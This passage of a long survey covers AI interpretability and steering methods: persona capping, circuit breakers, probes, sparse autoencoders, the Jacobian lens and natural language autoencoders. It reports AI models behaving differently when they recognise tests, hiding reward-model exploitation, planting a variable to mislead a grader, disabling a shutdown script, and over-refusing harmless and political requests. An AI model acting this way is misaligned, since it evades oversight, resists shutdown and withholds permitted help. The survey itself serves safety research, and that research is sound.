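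These prompts originally drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave them succeeding roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit using the same kinds of test they reported, which may make the result look better than it is. They then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Llama's original reply had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

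The axis measures distance from the Assistant, which is only correlated with harm. In Qwen, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the roles, the correlation between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers one turn later had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52.

A limit set in one language may also be wrong in another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two separate English runs. In all 30 other languages, the model's average default activation was below the English limit, so capping would alter even its normal behaviour. The change tended to be larger for languages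 with a smaller share of web text.

Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how this would affect the answers. They found that ordinary steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate of clearly harmful help across nine languages from 51% to 23% at the highest strength. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made a difference of only about two percentage points. The direction seems to transfer between languages better than the limit does, much as probes often rank examples well on new data while their thresholds fail.

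### Persona vectors and steering during training

Lu and colleagues built on *Persona Vectors*, in which Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The method needs only a description of the trait in words. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure uses the description to produce one group of responses with the trait and another without it. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Developers can use it to monitor or suppress the trait.

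Researchers can also use the vectors to detect unintended changes to a model's character from fine-tuning. If the average activation on a fixed set of questions moves along the sycophancy vector during training, the model has probably become more sycophantic. Lu and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues detected changes in behaviour this way. Before training starts, researchers can compare the responses in a dataset with the model's own responses to the same prompts. If the dataset's responses score higher along the vector, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic.

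Chen and colleagues proposed preventing such changes by steering *towards* the unwanted trait during training and then removing the steering. A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a model's activations have an average component of 2 along the sycophancy vector, and the responses in a new dataset are most likely when the component is 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the missing 3. If the developers add 3 throughout training, the model can already fit that aspect of the data, so training doesn't change the weights to supply it. When the developers remove the steering, the component returns to 2.

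Steering away from sycophancy during training would make the weights more sycophantic, because they would have to offset the steering as well as fit the data. The model can be steered away from sycophancy after training instead, but this leaves the changed weights in place and alters every response. Preventive steering depends on the vector capturing what the model would learn from the data. If the weights can produce sycophantic answers through another direction, training may still strengthen that direction. Lu and colleagues describe both preventive steering and the use of capping in real products as open challenges.

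### Training a model to disrupt harmful states

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that the internal states that normally lead to harmful answers no longer do. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the model can still answer if a prompt gets past the refusal. The researchers targeted that underlying ability, reasoning that many different attacks have to pass through similar internal states.

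The method uses two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. It compares the activations of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original, and minimises

$$L = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_s, h_s')\big) + c_r\,\|h_r - h_r'\|$$

where $h_s$ and $h_s'$ are the original and new activations on a harmful text, and $h_r$ and $h_r'$ are those on an ordinary one. The first term pushes activations on harmful text to be at right angles to what they were. If the original activation is (4, 3), a new activation of (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 and receives a penalty, while (−3, 4) has a similarity of zero and receives none. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

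Unlike steering, this method doesn't require a single direction for harm, because it moves each harmful activation away from that activation's original value. It also adds no computation when the model runs.

| | Mistral 7B, before and after | Llama 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, average over plain requests and nine kinds of attack | 76.7%, 9.8% | 38.1%, 3.8% |
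| Score on a conversation benchmark, out of 10 | 7.60, 7.53 | 8.05, 8.00 |
| Average on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | 65.4, 65.4 | 68.8, 68.3 |
| Harmless user requests refused | 2.0%, 3.4% | 2.2%, 6.2% |

Scores on benchmarks for general ability barely changed, but Llama refused almost three times as many harmless requests. A developer who checked only the benchmarks would have missed this, the main drawback. Training on harmful texts from broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against other kinds of harm better than training on texts from a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

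Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same texts and used them to halt generation. They set the thresholds so that the probes blocked about as many harmless requests as circuit breaking did. In five of the test settings, Llama answered 32.6% of harmful requests without protection, 9.0% with a linear probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Reading activations without changing them therefore gave most of the protection that circuit breaking did, although none of the attacks targeted the probe. After further tests, Schwinn (2024) concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original results may overestimate how robust circuit breakers are.

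Developers can also use a probe's score directly as a training signal. This is risky because studies report that it can make the behaviour harder to detect as well as reduce it.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants different behaviour can also ask for it in the system prompt or fine-tune the model on examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these options for 500 concepts on two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

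The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets $3/(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1) = 1.5$, and an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0. This penalises steering so strong that the model talks about the bridge and ignores the question. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text.

| Method | Steering score, out of 2 | Detection AUROC |
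|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns changes to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

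The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Marks and Tegmark's work suggests this is because the direction that best separates two classes can differ from the one along which the concept varies. Detection was also fairly easy here, since a classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.914.

For every method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well. Wu and colleagues therefore chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept and tested it on separate instructions, so a badly chosen strength doesn't explain the low scores. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for difference in means stayed at about 0.24. Prompting may therefore have an even greater advantage on today's models.

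*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later reported better results for sparse autoencoders, which came close to LoRA on AxBench when labelled examples guided the choice and naming of features. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

AxBench tested how well methods can add a concept for a cooperative user, but suppression often has to work against a user who is trying to get around it, and that user can argue against a system prompt. When Lee and colleagues restricted models to one subject, conditional steering beat a prompt with the same instruction for most subjects. No comparison as large as AxBench settles which method is best for suppression, but AxBench's results are a good reason to try a prompt first and to include one as a baseline.

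### Steering in safety audits

In an audit, researchers can suppress a concept to find out how a model behaves without it. This is particularly useful when a model detects that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic examined this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for AI safety grew stronger during training. They were also active when the model processed a series of emails designed to elicit blackmail.

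Anthropic's researchers then steered the model to weaken its representation of being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they used sparse autoencoder features and directions from contrast pairs, such as statements that a scenario was fictional or real. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that, in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer audit conversations, the model said much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

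The increase suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them. If so, the unsteered results were too favourable. But steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to testing. A feature for AI safety may also carry information about what safe behaviour is, not just whether the scenario is a test, so suppressing it could cause misbehaviour directly. Steering equally strongly along unrelated directions can help rule out general damage, but not this direct effect. Hua describes work on model organisms trained to act differently when tested. These offer a better check because researchers know in advance what steering should reveal.

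The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mention being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Who decides what to suppress

These methods can be used whether or not the concept is harmful. The contrast pairs define what the model will avoid, and whoever writes them can choose criticism of a government as easily as instructions for a weapon. Cyberey and Evans point out that whether people regard a restriction as safety or censorship depends on their values.

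They measured refusals in three open-weight models that DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 model into versions of Qwen. The politically sensitive prompts came from two collections of questions that the Chinese Communist Party would probably object to.

| Model size | Harmful prompts refused | Politically sensitive prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.6% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
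| 7 billion | 23.0% | 32.4% | 2.0% |
| 32 billion | 25.7% | 43.6% | 1.8% |

All three models refused political questions more often than harmful requests. They also skipped their written reasoning on 60% to 75% of the political prompts, but on at most about 5% of the harmful ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in refusals, because the makers of one collection picked questions that an earlier Qwen model refused.

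Political refusals can have a separate direction. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), ablating a direction for political sensitivity eliminated political refusals in every model in one comparison, while ablating directions for sentiment or formality, or random directions, reduced them by at most 8.3 percentage points. In one model, the political direction overlapped little with the safety direction. A developer may therefore be able to restrict political answers without changing much else, and an audit of safety refusals might not detect the restriction. Steering can also undo such a restriction. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters originally refused to answer a question about what young Chinese people think of their political system, but gave a balanced answer when steered.

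Restrictions of this kind also tend to block more than their apparent target. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four models from Chinese developers refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy. Two smaller open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, refused 36.8% and 22.2%. The effect also appeared in four American models, which refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about the democracy.

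The four Chinese models were most likely to refuse requests that involved organising people, even in support of the government. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three that never declined this task correctly classified 95.2% of such criticism as not organising anyone. This shows that a model can represent a narrow distinction while its refusals follow a broader one. A steering rule based on the broader concept would have the same fault. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the refusals depend on a concept direction.

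Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. When Liu and colleagues repeated the requests in Chinese, 23% of the answers avoided helping without openly refusing (for instance, by sending the user to official channels), compared with 2% in English. Steering can also change the content of an answer without causing a refusal, and a user who sees only the steered answer has nothing to compare it with.

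## What a direction leaves unexplained

Developers can detect or suppress a concept along a direction without knowing why the model represents it there. That becomes a problem when someone has to decide what a flagged reply means. In a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its system prompt told it to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined this case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

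Suppose a deception probe gives that reply a high score. A developer who wants to respond sensibly still has to find out several things:

- **How the model computed the signal.** It may have noticed that 491 and 492 don't match, formed a plan to mislead, or reacted to a line in the system prompt about keeping tool outputs from the user.
- **What later layers do with it.** The signal may shape the reply or have no effect on it.
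- **Whether the probe will work in new situations,** such as when a tool returns the wrong file instead of the wrong number.
- **What else matters in the activations** that nobody has trained a probe to find.

A direction's score alone doesn't show whether the direction will work in new situations or whether the model's reply depends on it. Tests on new data give evidence about new situations, but only about those similar to the tests. For example, earlier lie detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Ablation, which removes the direction from the model's activations, can show whether the reply depends on it.

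Simple arithmetic gives part of the answer about how the model computed the signal. Because the residual stream is a sum, the dot product of a direction $d$ with the stream after layer $L$ is also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each block:

$$d \cdot r^{(L)} = d \cdot r^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(d \cdot a^{(i)} + d \cdot m^{(i)}\right)$$

If a score of 5 consists of 0.5 from the embedding, 3 from the attention block at layer 14 and 1.5 from everything else, then layer 14 is the layer to investigate. But the sum doesn't show which tokens that attention block drew on or what information it took from them. It also counts a block that wrote along some other direction as contributing nothing, even if layer 14 depended on that block's output.

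The weights give similar clues about later layers. If a neuron's input weights are $w$, then adding one unit of the direction $d$ to the residual stream changes the neuron's input by $w \cdot d$, ignoring normalisation. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that such downstream connections predict which features will steer a model's behaviour. However, analysing one direction cannot show which other directions someone should have looked for.

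Four other methods aim to explain more. Applied to the moment when the model writes "491", they would give a researcher quite different things to work with:

| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Deception probe | One score |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features and their strengths |
| Circuit analysis | A diagram of which features made "491" more or less likely |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words |
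| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs of text |

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation $h$ into a long list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. In the standard early version, training minimises

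$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features. People or language models usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

The penalty on features makes the autoencoder miss weak signals. Suppose an activation contains a concept with strength $z$ along a feature's direction, and no other feature overlaps with it. The best feature value $f$ minimises $(z - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = z - \lambda/2$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, a concept of strength 2 appears as 1.5, and one of strength 0.4 disappears. A probe trained on the original activation could still use the weaker concept. Later designs reduce this shrinkage, but they also have to leave out some of the information in the activation.

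The resulting list of concepts is also far from complete. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

### Circuits

Circuit analysis traces chains of cause and effect between features. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Attribution graphs, a recent form of the method, use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to a single output.

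The arithmetic case shows what this can add to a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found features for "ends in 91" that were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its reply, it attended more strongly to this early answer than to the tool's result, so the reply seems to have come mainly from its own calculation. A developer might therefore train the model to report disagreements with its tools, instead of treating the reply as a sign of scheming. The graph explains why the model wrote 491, but doesn't fully explain why it failed to mention the tool's result, 492.

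An attribution graph covers one output, so it doesn't show that the model uses the same steps elsewhere. It also leaves out anything that the features it is built from miss. In 2025, Amodei wrote that researchers had manually found only a small number of circuits, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

### Where simple probes won

In tests on harmful requests published in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary linear probes did better than probes built from a few of a sparse autoencoder's features. If those features were cleaner versions of the model's concepts, a probe built from them should rely less on accidents of its training data, and the team had expected such probes to generalise better to new kinds of data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which members of the team published later that year, reports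 that this expectation was mostly false.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tested probes built on sparse autoencoder features in conditions where they thought the features might help, including few examples, wrong labels and distribution shift. These probes outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods also spotted accidental correlations in a dataset about as well as the features did.

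This is to be expected, because an ordinary probe can use its labels to choose any direction in the activation, while the autoencoder has fixed its features and discarded some information before anyone supplies a label. The results show that a readable probe isn't necessarily robust, but they don't count against using the features to find concepts that have no labels. Nanda and colleagues consider sparse autoencoders useful for this and cite cases in which the autoencoders revealed a hidden goal, planning ahead, and signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing.

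The hidden goal comes from an exercise in which Anthropic asked four teams to find a flaw in a model. The model had learned about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The flawed model exploited many of these biases and hid that it was doing so. Several teams found the flaw, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

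Later tests used AI agents instead of human teams. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the biases. In their own experiments, an autoencoder trained on generic text found individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. So an unsupervised tool can miss a concept if its training data rarely contain it.

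### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens finds directions by their effects on what a model says, instead of by comparing labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a tiny change to an activation changes the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

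$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. An activation that scores highly along the direction for "trick" tends to make the model output "trick" now or later.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the output weights to a middle layer as if all layers used the same coordinates. Suppose the output vector for "trick" is (1, 0), but the layers in between typically double an activation's second entry and move it to the first position. The Jacobian lens therefore uses the direction (0, 2) at the middle layer. For the activation (0.1, 3), the Jacobian lens gives "trick" a score of 6 before normalisation, while the logit lens gives it 0.1.

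Gurnee and colleagues found words in these lists that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and ablating those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent. When they suppressed the whole set of representations that the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning that it had to do internally, which is evidence that the model uses these representations.

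Because the lens averages a direction's effects over contexts, it misses a direction that makes "trick" more likely in half of them and equally less likely in the other half. The basic version also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of a model's layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October edition of *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to token positions with unreliable gradients. They grouped similar activations, fitted a separate Jacobian to each group, and combined these using learned weights that mostly discarded the bad groups. This method revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

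Outside assessments are mixed. Anthropic published a commentary in which Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much older and smaller model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations. Ranked word lists carry this risk because someone who looks through thousands of them will find some that fit almost any story.

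*Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that using the lens as a monitor adds almost no computation to text generation if it checks only a small set of words. But choosing those words still requires knowing what to look for.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, turns an activation into text and then tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Both halves begin as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the activation into the first copy's prompt in place of a token's embedding, and this copy writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, which has only the layers up to the one being studied, reads the explanation and predicts the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for text that lets the second predict well. They measure success by the fraction of variance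 explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always predicting the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be attending to. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text that still reconstructed activations well. To check the final explanations for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse.

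The best evidence for NLAs comes from problems that nobody would have trained a probe to find. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA explanations described the user as a Russian speaker before the prompt mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

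In another case, researchers told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a variable, "No_macro_used=True". The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had not written anything about misleading one.

In the arithmetic case, the explanations mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave the answer that contradicted the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A deception probe might give a high score at that token whether or not the model had planned to deceive.

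They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They used NLAs to explain 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If each explanation independently had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would be flagged. The measure is therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model thinks it is being tested.

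In the audit of the model with reward-model biases, agents with an NLA could identify the underlying flaw without seeing any training data, while the sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help, with or without the data. But the NLA was a copy of the flawed model, which had been trained on documents about the biases, so its output may have come partly from that training rather than from the activation it was given. That is acceptable when the aim is to find a flaw, but it weakens the claim that a particular activation contained the information. The layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

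NLA explanations also contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Researchers need to know whether the claims about the model's thinking are true, but they can usually check only the claims about the text.

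A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, while NLAs use a language model, which is more flexible. That flexibility might let NLAs find information that linear probes miss, such as concepts with curved representations. But the language model can also make up plausible details, and no one can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* therefore objects that NLAs neither explain the mechanism nor give a readout that a monitor could trust.

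Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript with an NLA takes about 5 million tokens of output, so an NLA is better suited to investigating a few flagged passages than to monitoring all traffic. A probe that needs little compute could flag those passages.

### Does safety work need the mechanism?

Amodei argues for aiming at a full explanation. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argues that talking to a model can't reliably reveal such tendencies, because deceit is what the examiner is trying to detect. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. In 2025 he would have bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years, but he feared that powerful AI would arrive sooner. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

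Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think large models, like many complex systems, are too complicated to reduce to an account people can follow, and that research should start from high-level patterns. *Representation Engineering*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, took this top-down approach. Their argument is strong against seeking a complete account of a model. It is weaker against explaining one event, as in the arithmetic case, where a few features accounted for much of the answer.

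Nanda considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025. In remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he doesn't expect anyone to understand models well enough to give robust guarantees. An auditor who wants to rule out deception has to account for everything that might conceal it, and an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. Nanda concludes that no interpretability method will reliably find deception on its own, so developers should combine it with other safeguards. This applies to both probes and circuits.

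In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that their team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would measure its work by success on safety-related tasks. This change can look like a rejection of mechanistic explanation. One of their main examples is an audit in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising that it was being tested raised its rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than a simple steering vector.

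The team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Without examining its activations, the researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. They clarified the prompt, and the model then always complied, which confirmed their guess.

One way to tell an argument about priorities from an argument against mechanism is to ask whether it would still hold if researchers had another thirty years. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument mostly would, because more time doesn't make a model simpler. The DeepMind team's central claim depends on advanced AI possibly arriving soon and on what the next researcher could most usefully do, so their argument mostly wouldn't. They say they don't consider ambitious reverse-engineering useless and would welcome a complicated method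 that verifiably worked. They also concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. One reader made this objection, pointing out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used.

But part of their case is a judgement about feasibility, which new evidence could change. Cammarata argues that researchers turned to tools like sparse autoencoders because they wrongly thought that networks themselves were unreadable. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and data the same, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If large language models are similar, researchers could trace circuits directly through the neurons, perhaps with AI agents running the experiments.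 Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (The Information, 2026) reports that the work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire.

Anthropic announced its own change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, the method that worked on Gemini's shutdown problem will become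 less useful, and monitors that use activations will matter more.

The other main reason is a growing number of incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what drove its decision, which are causal questions that a probe's score leaves open. Anthropic has therefore postponed a complete account of its models, but it now needs more explanations of particular events. This doesn't necessarily mean abandoning Amodei's goal for 2027, since a tool could detect most problems without explaining how the whole model works.
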